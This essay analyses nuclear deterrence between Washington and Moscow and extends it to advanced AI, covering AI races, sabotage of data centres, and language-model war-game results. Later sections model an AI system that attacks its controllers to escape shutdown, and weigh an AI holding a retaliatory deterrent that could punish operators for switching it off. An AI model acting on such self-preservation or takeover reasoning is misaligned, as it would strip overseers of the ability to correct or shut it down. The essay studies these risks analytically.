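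The two sides also disagreed about what could be won in Europe. Soviet planners thought their SS-20 missiles might discourage NATO from using nuclear weapons while Soviet tanks advanced. By the mid-1980s, the General Staff believed its forces might reach the English Channel without a massive nuclear war. Schlesinger had feared that Moscow might think the United States would keep its long-range weapons out of a European war. He therefore promoted plans for limited nuclear strikes to link those weapons to the defence of Europe.

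Soviet officers doubted that a nuclear war could stay limited. Grechko had said that the Soviet Union would respond with full force to any American use of nuclear weapons. Schlesinger thought this doubt was useful, because Soviet leaders who expected a small strike to lead to total war had more reason to avoid provoking that strike. The disagreement over limited war could therefore strengthen deterrence before a war but make a war much harder to stop.

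### Factories that kept producing

American analysts often inferred Soviet intentions from the number of missiles, assuming that the military had asked for them. Hines's interviewees said that the arms industry usually had the final word. It sometimes built weapons the armed forces did not want, and at one time it ran 12 intercontinental missile programmes. When the leadership met in July 1969 to choose between two new missiles, the SS-17 and the SS-19, it decided to build both. Officials objected to cuts in production because workers would lose their jobs.

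The same pressures affected whether missiles could survive an attack. At a 1966 meeting, a deputy defence minister objected that strengthening silos would use money that could pay for 72 more launchers. Iurii Mozzhorin, who ran the main missile institute, replied that they could build even more if they made them out of wood. Grechko preferred large numbers, and he cancelled a mobile missile in 1968. The Soviet Union later hardened its silos and developed mobile missiles, but its early choices produced a force that the Soviets considered fragile even though it looked enormous to Americans.

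Hines concludes that American restraint would probably not have stopped the Soviet build-up. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the interviews, was not persuaded that industry had so much influence. Some of the officers were also blaming old rivals. When Dmitrii Ustinov, a career overseer of the arms industry, became defence minister in 1976, one general felt that the military "had been taken over by the enemy". But people from the arms industry described the same imbalance. Similar interests had also affected American forces, as the Navy and Air Force showed in 1960. If Soviet production was partly driven by industry's interests, the size of the arsenal is poor evidence of how much Soviet leaders thought was enough.

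### Why they could not simply tell each other

The political scientist James Fearon argued that rational states can go to war because each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. War is costly, so there is usually a settlement that both sides would prefer. To find it, they need to agree roughly on what would happen if they fought, but each hopes to get better terms by seeming stronger or more determined than it is.

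Suppose an attacker values its prize at 30 units and its cities at 200, so it will attack if it thinks the chance of retaliation is below 15 per cent. The defender knows that its hidden submarines make the chance 40 per cent, but the attacker thinks it is 10 per cent. Both sides would be better off if the attacker knew the truth. The defender can announce the true figure, but a defender with only a 5 per cent chance of retaliating would make the same announcement. It could prove its claim by revealing where the submarines are, but then they would no longer be safe. So it may build more weapons that the attacker can see, and the attacker may interpret those as preparation for a first strike.

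The Cold War record fits the argument fairly well. The Soviet Union denied seeking the ability to destroy American missiles, but Podvig finds that its denials had almost no effect on the American debate. Soviet officers also disregarded American statements about deterrence. To strengthen deterrence, the Carter administration leaked the essence of its 1980 targeting directive so that Soviet leaders would know the United States could threaten their personal power and their control of the state. The Soviet interviewees took the directive as a plan for a surprise attack on their leadership.

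The United States faced a similar problem with China. In 1957 Mao told a meeting of Communist leaders in Moscow that a nuclear war might kill half of humanity, but that the other half would survive and imperialism would be gone. Some American officials took remarks like this to mean that Mao considered *D* in the inequality small, and that China would therefore be exceptionally hard to deter.

Mao had good reason to exaggerate. China had no nuclear weapons in 1957, so it could discourage nuclear threats only by seeming not to fear them. His later remark that nobody could bomb his cities once he had six bombs suggests that he cared about the cities. His bravado may have made China less safe, because a government has more reason to attack a rival before it gets the bomb if it expects the rival to be undeterrable afterward. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff considered such an attack in the early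 1960s, although it is hard to say how much Mao's words influenced them.

Fearon's argument does not explain every misreading. Soviet planners misread American silos because they did not consider that Americans had measured destruction differently, and this mistake did not depend on anyone lying.

### One balance, several measures

The political scientists Robert Jervis and David Logan have shown that states can interpret the same nuclear balance differently. The forces of the late 1970s are an example.

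| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles and bombers | More than 2,000 | More than 2,500 |
| Warheads on them | About 10,000 | Nearly 6,000 |
| Weight that the newest large land-based missiles could carry | About 2,000 pounds | 7,000 to 20,000 pounds |

Americans who feared for the Minuteman silos focused on heavy Soviet missiles, which could carry many powerful warheads. A Soviet planner could look instead at the number of American warheads, their accuracy and the submarines that carried many of them. Soviet analysts calculated nuclear power from the number, yield and accuracy of weapons, and they estimated that better accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal by the early 1980s. The Soviet Union had by then gained an advantage on some measures, but its leaders did not feel safer.

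Soviet writers also looked beyond the strategic balance to the "correlation of forces", a broad judgment of the international situation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (1981). The article added that no Soviet authority supported the American theory of a "window of vulnerability", a period when Soviet missiles could supposedly destroy most of America's silo-based missiles. Americans who were alarmed about the window assumed that Soviet leaders were making the same calculation.

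Most of these comparisons should not matter to a state that wants only to retaliate against cities, but Soviet leaders disagreed. Danilevich compared mutual assured destruction to a theoretical conclusion, because nobody could guarantee that a retaliatory strike would be launched or would do the expected damage. His doubt was about *p*, and a larger force seemed to guard against that uncertainty.

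### What treaties settled

Treaties did most to narrow disagreements about things that inspectors and satellites could count. The two governments agreed limits on launchers, exchanged data and later allowed inspections. Neither side had to guess about missiles in known silos, which made it harder to repeat the invented "missile gap" of 1960. Counting was less useful for judging how many missiles would survive an attack, since that depended on accuracy, command systems and how quickly a leader decided.

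The two governments also reached some agreement about damage. In 1985 President Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Soviet planners had told their leaders the same thing in 1968, and the public statement gave Americans one less reason to believe Pipes. But it did not establish how much damage would deter either side, and both governments kept planning to fight if deterrence failed.

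The superpowers never fully agreed on what made the balance stable. Washington considered large land-based missiles destabilizing because they were threatening and vulnerable. Burr and Savranskaya report that Soviet officials understood the argument but kept building the missiles because they were cheaper than submarines and Soviet geography made submarines hard to deploy. Moscow could reasonably suspect that a rule against such missiles would favour the side with better access to the sea.

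START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, declared that strengthening strategic stability was in the interests of both countries. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that each side had used its own idea of stability to promote the reductions it wanted. The two governments could agree to cut weapons without agreeing on why a smaller force was safer, but they could not settle by treaty how much either of them feared an attack. Their shared count of weapons also broke down well before a later treaty, New START, expired. Russia stopped supplying data under it in 2023, and the United States soon did the same.

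## How much retaliatory capacity would deter an AI system

Washington and Moscow could count each other's missiles, even though they misjudged each other's fears. Advanced AI "escapes easy counting", according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, so two rivals might each believe they would win a war.

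Writers on AI and deterrence often merge three situations: states using advanced AI against each other, people facing an AI system that acts against them, and two AI systems in conflict. Most of the literature concerns states. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), for example, treats the AI race as a series of games between the United States and China. A few authors model people facing an AI system, and work on conflict between AI systems focuses on bargaining and commitments. None of the authors discussed here states how much retaliatory capacity would deter an AI system. The worked examples below use invented numbers, so they show what the answer depends on but don't estimate it.

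### States armed with advanced AI

A government that owns advanced AI still has cities to lose, so *D*, how bad it considers retaliation, need not change much. AI could change *G*, the gain from attacking, and *p*, the chance that retaliation arrives. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could gain a "strategic monopoly" that left its rivals at its mercy, which would make *G* enormous. They also fear that AI might find submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence, which would bring *p* close to zero.

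Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, doubt that *p* would fall so far. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear weapons are simple, old technology. American weapons are spread among silos, bombers and submarines and are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, although the links that carry launch orders may be a weak point. Rendall and colleagues add that James Fearon expects countermeasures to thwart even a superintelligence's attempts to disarm a nuclear state.

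*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that a state can gain a decisive advantage only if it reduces the harm it expects from retaliation to an acceptable level. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks that even an early superintelligence would probably miss some weapons, possibly leaving dozens of warheads to retaliate. At the 80 and 90 per cent rates used earlier, about 26 of 36 surviving warheads would arrive, which might be enough to destroy ten cities. If AI-designed defences let only 20 per cent through, about six would arrive. Six thermonuclear warheads would still deter an attack for any ordinary gain, but perhaps not one by leaders who believed they could rule the world permanently.

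A state that expected to lose its deterrent could take desperate measures. Goldstein and Salib mention giving more people the authority to launch, building systems that launch automatically, and threatening to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile on the state's own territory, which missile defences could not prevent. They call such measures extraordinarily dangerous.

Like any minimum deterrent, a surviving nuclear force would protect only what its owner would fight a nuclear war over. Goldstein and Salib expect that if China won the race to AGI, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory but probably not Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

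### A race with no second strike

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that nuclear deterrence has no counterpart in the race to build AGI. In his model, two states can each deploy an AGI first, at a cost of *I*. With probability π the system does what its builder wants, and the builder wins most of a prize worth *V*, leaving its rival a share *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. The expected payoffs are:

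- for the state that deploys first, (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- for the state that waits, *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever

***V* > *I* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*) × π)**

This formula does not contain *D*. Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an even chance of being safe, a catastrophe would cost each state 200, and the loser gets nothing. Each state would then rather deploy than let its rival do so if the prize exceeds 20, but would prefer deploying to having no AGI at all only if the prize exceeds 220. Tan calls the range between these limits the "suicide region". Raising the cost of the catastrophe to 400 moves the upper limit to 420 and leaves the lower one at 20, so a worse catastrophe widens the region but does not slow the race.

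Fear of a careless rival makes this worse. If a state thinks its own system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 45 per cent, it will deploy however small the prize, because letting the rival go first adds five percentage points to the risk of losing 200.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that waits is safe and only an attacker risks *D*. If π is the chance that a first strike disarms the victim, the attacker should strike only if the prize exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) ÷ π. When *I* is zero, this means the attacker is deterred under the condition *p* × *D* > *G*, where *p* is 1 − π and *G* is π times the prize.

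The algebra is sound, but it depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the state waits. Tan acknowledges Abraham, Kavner and Moon's (2025) finding that mutual restraint can be stable if states choose before the race begins and the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. He also assumes that the winner would dominate the loser completely, leaving "no credible threat of a second strike". Goldstein and Salib's argument about nuclear weapons casts doubt on that assumption.

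Retaliation would hurt the winner much more than the loser, so it would not cancel out. If the loser had a 30 per cent chance of doing 200 units of damage to the winner, the prize would have to exceed 80 instead of 20 before either state preferred to deploy. Tan's remedies include a liability that only the deploying party pays, which works in the same way. Making the threat credible is the harder problem. A state might use nuclear weapons if its rival tried to subjugate it, but it is hard to believe it would do so merely because the rival had deployed an AI system.

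### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a more believable threat. States would deter one another from bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because data centres are easy to damage.

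MAIM's name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, but it works differently. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that MAIM is a form of preemption and needs no secure second strike, because the sabotage would come before the rival had succeeded. In the inequality, it mainly lowers *G* by making the project likely to fail. Unlike nuclear forces, each side's data centres have to stay exposed for MAIM to work, so Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid drastic efforts to harden them.

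Researchers at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, objected that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. If so, the state may as well try. Suppose success is worth 100 and the project costs 5. Sabotage would have to work more than 95 per cent of the time to make the attempt not worthwhile, unless it also did damage beyond the project.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, doubts that sabotage could be so reliable. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers can restore an earlier version of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A state that expected only a delay might continue its AI project, so its rival would have to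 threaten targets unconnected with AI, which would be much more likely to lead to war. MIRI also doubts that spies could tell when a rival had crossed a line such as fully automated AI research, because developers would approach it gradually.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond, and that a vague threat can still deter. They also argue that MAIM would be useful even if it only slowed a determined state or made it spend money on protection. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a policy, but in making it they concede that the threat might not deter. The conditions for stability are also demanding. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), each side needs to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it.

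Delaney estimates about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 per cent chance that it would then resort to serious sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives a 25 per cent chance that such threats or attacks would slow AI development by at least six months. The estimates are personal judgments, and raising each by ten percentage points would increase the result to 39 per cent.

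### People facing an AI system

*D* has no obvious meaning when the attacker is an AI system. Saying that a system values something means only that its choices favour some outcomes over others. Losing a data centre matters to the system if it needs that hardware to bring those outcomes about. If other hardware can carry on the work, the loss may only delay it briefly. A system that cares only about finishing its present task might lose nothing by being destroyed afterwards.

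A retaliatory threat also works only if the system gives weight to delayed harm. Economists describe patience with a discount factor, the value today of one unit of reward due one period from now. Suppose retaliation would mean a loss of 200 for the system but would arrive after 100 periods. A system with a discount factor of 0.99 would treat this as a loss of about 73 today, and one with a factor of 0.95 would treat it as a loss of about 1. If either could gain 10 by attacking, a 14 per cent chance of retaliation would deter the first, but even certain retaliation would not deter the second. A submarine that can wait for days before it fires would be a good deterrent only against a system that gave enough weight to harm days away.

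Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, uses the same idea to ask when an AI system would attack the people who control it. In his model, the system receives one unit of reward in each period that it runs, and in each period people might shut it down permanently. The system can instead attack. The attack always succeeds, and after a one-time loss of reward, the system runs forever with no risk of shutdown.

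With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown in each period, cooperation is worth about 50 units to the AI system. An attack is worth 99 units before subtracting the system's losses from it, so those losses must exceed about 49 units to make attacking worse than cooperating. The table applies the formula to other cases.

| Discount factor | Chance of shutdown in each period | Cost needed to deter an attack |
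|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1% | None |
| 0.95 | 1% | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 49 |
| 0.99 | 10% | 90 |

The impatient system in the first row does not attack even if attacking is free, because it would give up one period's reward for safety it hardly values. The last row shows a problem with threatening shutdown, which is that the more likely shutdown is, the more the system gains by removing the people who could order it. A Soviet leader who feared an American attack similarly had more reason to strike first. Saklakov also proves that if the system loses nothing by attacking, no peaceful arrangement is stable, because people who understand this will try to shut it down first.

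Assuming that an attack always succeeds makes the threshold too high. If a failed attack led to immediate shutdown, the system with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown when it cooperates would gain nothing by attacking once the chance of failure exceeded about 49 per cent, even if attacking had no other drawback. People could deter it without being sure of defeating it, but the chance of failure needed depends on what the system expects from cooperating. If that chance of shutdown were 10 per cent, the chance of failure would have to exceed about 91 per cent.

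Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more optimistic. He imagines a system that can either buy or steal zinc that people own. It buys if people can impose a penalty, such as a fine or a cap on its electricity, that would leave it worse off than trading, and if it believes they would do so. They have reason to impose the penalty only if doing so would hurt them less than the theft. If people are too weak to impose penalties, they might still move to a rival system, or refuse to produce more than they need to live on unless the system pays in advance. The system might also leave them enough to keep producing because it wants their future output. In his model, the worst outcome requires that people can neither punish the system nor leave it, and that the system cares little about the future.

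A patient system is dangerous in Saklakov's model, where attacking protects its future, but safer in Thompson's, where attacking destroys future output that it would otherwise take or buy. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether the system needs people. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) describes two ways people can affect an AI, through what they supply, such as labour and chips, and through the harm they can inflict. If machines can replace the labour, people can no longer threaten the AI by refusing to work, and only the threat of harm remains.

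Changes in the law could also make peace more attractive. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AGIs basic private-law rights, arguing that trade creates great value in the long run and violence destroys it. A system that can get much of what it wants by trading has less to gain from an attack, so *G* falls and a weaker threat is enough to deter it. They accept that catastrophic conflict could still arise.

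The system and the people might also disagree about *p*. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein thinks such misjudgments are especially likely between AI and humanity because AI capabilities are hard to measure, people cannot easily interpret the systems, and the two sides analyze information differently. Capabilities might also jump suddenly, so a bargain that suited both sides could soon stop suiting one of them. Rendall and colleagues describe a resulting security dilemma, in which each side has a reason to strike first even if both would rather cooperate.

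### Two AI systems in conflict

Greater intelligence would not necessarily prevent conflict between AI systems, because capable agents may still fight if they have false beliefs about each other's abilities or cannot make binding promises (*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* models agents that can commit themselves in advance, without assuming that they will reach an equilibrium where neither could do better by changing its own strategy. Saklakov leaves the case of several AGIs to future work. This literature explains why systems might make threats, but not how much capacity a system would need to retain after an attack for its threats to work.

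Counting a system's copies, as strategists count warheads, can overstate its chance of surviving an attack, because copies of the same software are likely to have the same flaws. If each of 1,000 copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 99.996 per cent. But if a shared flaw lets the attacker disable all of them half the time, that chance is at most about 50 per cent, however many copies there are. Missiles of one design also share flaws, but identical software may do so to a greater degree.

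Even if an AI system's copies have no shared flaw and one survives an attack, that copy may be able to do very little, whereas one surviving thermonuclear warhead can destroy a city. Residual capacity, meaning the harm the system could still cause after the attack, is a better measure than the number of surviving copies.

Suppose an opponent would gain 10 by disabling the system, and the surviving part has a 90 per cent chance of being able to retaliate. Retaliation at full strength would cause the opponent a loss of 200. If harm scales evenly with capacity, the system needs to keep 10 ÷ (0.9 × 200), or about 6 per cent of its capacity, to deter the attack. In the example of 1,000 copies, an average of ten would survive. That is only 1 per cent, so the threat would fail to deter even though the system would almost certainly survive in some form.

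The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Opponent's gain | Opponent's loss from full retaliation | Residual capacity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm scales evenly | 10 | 200 | 6% |
| The opponent has backups | 10 | 20 | 56% |
| Its backups are better still | 10 | 10 | Even 100% is too little |
| Disabling the rival wins a much larger prize | 100 | 200 | 56% |
| Disabling the rival wins everything | 200 | 200 | Even 100% is too little |
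| Harm is impossible below a quarter of full capacity | 10 | 200 | 25% |

In the last row, the opponent might be able to repair minor damage as fast as it occurred. A surviving 20 per cent would then deter nothing, although it is more than three times the amount required in the first row. Minimum deterrence relied on a few surviving weapons being terrible enough to deter an attack. That may not hold for an AI system whose power comes from running at scale, or against an opponent that can replace what it loses.

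### An AI system with its own deterrent

Giving AI systems a secure means of retaliation, as submarines do for nuclear states, might make them less likely to attack one another. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) summarizes a related argument by the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, who expects that people and AGI will each be able to eliminate the other but does not trust this to keep the peace. He thinks humanity's best option would be to surrender first if the chance that AGI has cooperative motives is above a fairly moderate threshold. This would be very risky, because people could not easily check those motives beforehand or take back control afterwards.

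There are stronger reasons to think that a retaliatory capacity held by an AI system would be dangerous. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that states wanting credible threats would have a reason to hand more decisions to AI, because a threat is easier to believe if nobody can call it off. Incompatible commitments could then lead to a conflict that no person chose. Two of Rendall's co-authors had also argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that states relying on deterrence might favour AI systems trained to threaten large numbers of people, though they conceded that states would train systems to serve their own interests anyway.

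A deterrent would protect even an AI system that turned out to have harmful goals. Its operators would need to be able to switch it off, but if it could punish them for trying, it would have much of the safety from shutdown that Saklakov's system attacks in order to obtain. People may also be much easier to deter than software because they have no backups of their cities. Their position resembles the first row of the table, where a system needs only 6 per cent of its capacity. People trying to deter a system with backups would be in the second row's position and might need 56 per cent of theirs.

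## Why AI opponents may set the threshold differently

The 6 and 56 per cent figures come from invented values for what an opponent would gain and lose. Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary nuclear powers and recorded their choices, which gives limited evidence about how AI systems respond to nuclear threats.

### A tournament of simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear states. (He is not Keith Payne, the critic of minimum deterrence.) Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

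One state, Alpha, had 1,944 warheads and 16 army divisions. The other, Beta, had 347 warheads, 140 divisions and a leader with a reputation for unpredictability. The two states came into conflict in seven scenarios. Three could run for 40 turns, with allies watching for weakness or a rising power challenging a declining one. The other four, which had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, were a race for minerals, a standoff over territory, a plot to overthrow the government, and intelligence that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack.

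Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to the destruction of the enemy's capital and cities. The side that chose the more aggressive option generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a lead of five points won the game.

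At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats against cities. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession. The table's win counts exclude games in which a model played a copy of itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used a nuclear weapon | Games in which it reached a strategic threat |
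|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% |

GPT-5.2 changed most when games had a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without one and in every game with one. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the scenario. But the pattern resembles the behaviour Wohlstetter and Rowen feared from Soviet leaders, who might attack because waiting looked worse.

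### Threats that rarely worked

Kenneth Payne counted 268 nuclear-level moves after which he could observe the opponent's next choice. These included mild moves, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration". Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of the moves, and after 18 per cent of those at the tactical threshold, where a side actually fires a nuclear weapon. An appendix gives 14 per cent for actual use, or 4 cases out of 28, and one more case would have made it 18. *Shall we play a game*, Payne's summary for King's College London, gives the 25 per cent as the rate for tactical use. With only 28 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 4 to 33 per cent, so the discrepancy matters less than the small sample.

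Few threats worked, and those that did came from players that had already shown they would act. Of 285 explicit threats in the form "if you do this, we will do that", 27 per cent preceded a de-escalation. GPT-5.2 made 241 of them and Claude made 34, with about the same success rate.

These percentages measure whether a threat made an opponent back down in a crisis that had already started, with one side cast as the aggressor, whereas minimum deterrence is meant only to prevent a nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred in three of the 21 games. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser step, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the LessWrong forum, objects that Payne's totals for the models include these accidents. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in the scenario where it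 was told in the prompt that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". The results are more worrying for anyone who hopes that survivable arsenals will prevent all nuclear use, since nuclear weapons were used in 20 of the 21 games.

The tournament provides no evidence about how small a deterrent force can be. Under its rules, even in an all-out exchange a state lost roughly 18 per cent of its nuclear strength per turn, or up to twice that if it was much the weaker side. Beta's arsenal was larger than Britain's or France's, and it would have kept nearly two-thirds of it after one turn at the higher rate.

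### What the games can show

The rules scored territory and counted military losses, but not dead citizens. Suppose a leader is about to lose a dispute, and a nuclear strike offers a 40 per cent chance of reversing a loss worth 100. If retaliation adds no loss beyond the defeat already coming, striking gains 40 on average. A leader who valued the country's cities at 200, and put the chance of losing them at 60 per cent, would expect to lose 120 to retaliation and would hold back. The scoring left out most of *D*, the damage from retaliation, in the inequality *p* × *D* > *G*.

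Threats to destroy cities were also worth less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The models did not see each option's score, but they saw the results of each turn, so this rule may have contributed to the finding that threats worked mainly for players that had already acted.

The prompts pushed in the same direction. The prompt for the scenario about a plot to overthrow the government included the words "all options must be considered". The models were also playing characters modelled on early Cold War leaders, so their choices are weak evidence of what an AI system would do to protect itself or its own goals. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish every finding and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested, which has since happened.

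Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games produce data about language models and very little about people. That is a strong objection to using models as stand-ins for generals, but it matters much less when the opponent is itself a model. They also offer a plausible reason for the models' aggression. Models learn from published strategy, which is mostly about threats and resolve, and from official statements that exaggerate governments' willingness to use nuclear weapons. Little has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war.

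### Other experiments

The largest later test found much less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the wording and the country that the model advised, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike between 8 and 23 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended an actual strike most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

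Part of the gap between 1.9 and 95 per cent arises because the benchmark counted individual answers, while Payne's tournament counted whole games. An average tournament game involved about 31 decisions. If each had carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of a nuclear strike, about 45 per cent of games would have included one. The tournament's scoring, its deadlines and the way one strike led to another probably explain much of the rest. The benchmark's models also had no opponent to beat.

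The models' answers on the benchmark were also unstable. All five runs of the same question agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and three chose them more often when the prompt included added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. Jensen and colleagues report in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommended a strike far less often when the prompt had them reason in Japanese instead of English.

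Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested human players alongside the models. Max Lamparth and colleagues did in 2024, in a simulated crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options. They found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts, and that changes to the scenario shifted the models' answers considerably. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues reported in *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) that all five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. In their simulation, eight countries chose among 27 actions over 14 days, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and nuclear strikes were rare.

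### One surviving force, several readings

Two AI systems, or an AI system and a government, may disagree about whether a force that has survived an attack is enough to deter, because they value the outcomes differently. In the benchmark, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed significantly in their escalation choices. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers, but he cannot confirm this from outside OpenAI. Training on the same Cold War books may make models more alike, though mostly in their tendency to use coercion.

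They may also disagree about what has survived. An attacker can use photographs to confirm that a missile silo was destroyed, but not that an AI system has no hidden backup. In the earlier example, an opponent that put the chance of retaliation at 90 per cent was deterred if 6 per cent of the system's capacity survived. An opponent that put the chance at 30 per cent would be deterred only if about 17 per cent survived.

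The tournament offers some evidence that models make different errors about the same kind of opponent. GPT-5.2 tended to expect more restraint than it met, and Gemini tended to expect more aggression. Claude was once close to winning and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign that its rival's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out strike and won. People may also misjudge AI systems. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that people find nuclear threats more credible when they are backed by an automated system. A government might therefore overestimate *p* when facing an automated force that would hesitate.

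Washington and Moscow learned about each other, if slowly, over decades of crises. A new AI system has no such record, and the record it builds may mislead its opponents. For most of one game, GPT-5.2 made nuclear threats without carrying them out. Gemini concluded that it was bluffing and lost when GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign on turn 19. If threats count for little without a history behind them, a new system has a dangerous incentive to use force early so that others will believe its threats.

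Any estimate also goes out of date. Patell and Guest write that one state might not trust another's promise of restraint because AI could make the other state too powerful for its commitments to bind it, and because its intentions may change with its leaders. Both problems would be worse for AI systems, because a developer can change a system's abilities and behaviour in a single update. An opponent may also get better at finding hidden copies, so backups that deter it now may not deter it a year later.

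### Testing a copy

AI systems might be able to correct false beliefs about each other in a way that states could not. American planners could not test how Brezhnev would act in a thousand simulated crises, but an AI system's developer could give the other side a copy of the system to test, or let a neutral laboratory test one.

A potential attacker could use such a copy to estimate *p*. If the copy retaliated in all of 300 independent simulated attacks, the attacker could be 95 per cent confident that the chance of it not retaliating under the same conditions was below 1 per cent. A defender with a copy of the attacker could look for the threshold itself, which nobody could do with the Soviet Politburo. It could leave 1 per cent of its own simulated force intact, then 5, then 10, and note when the copy stopped attacking.

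Testers might read a copy's reasoning as well as watch its choices. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) treats access to agents' private reasoning as a main advantage over experiments with people. But the reasoning doesn't always predict the choice. In games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 often accurately explained how its restraint was losing the game and then chose restraint again.

Test results may not hold when conditions change. A tester who saw GPT-5.2 play only games without deadlines would have judged it far more cautious than it was in games with deadlines. Using a different language or adding a sentence can also change a model's answer, and nobody can test every possible crisis. A model that could tell a simulated attack from a real one might behave differently in each. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no method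 yet exists for verifying whether an advanced model would escalate catastrophically in military use.

Tests on a copy also show only what the system would choose to do, not whether it would survive the attack, and its threat depends on both. To judge whether it would survive, the opponent would need to know how many copies exist, what hardware they run on and whether one flaw could disable them all. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that outsiders can probably see a good deal of today's AI development, because training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialized chips, but warns that this could change. Chip counts would give rivals a common measure, as launcher counts did, but would not show what the software could do.

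### Why a system might refuse

An AI that hands over a complete copy of itself to prove it can retaliate could destroy its own deterrent, because an opponent that studies the copy at leisure might find a flaw that every copy shares. States with hidden missiles face a similar trade-off, but seeing one submarine does not show an enemy how to sink the others.

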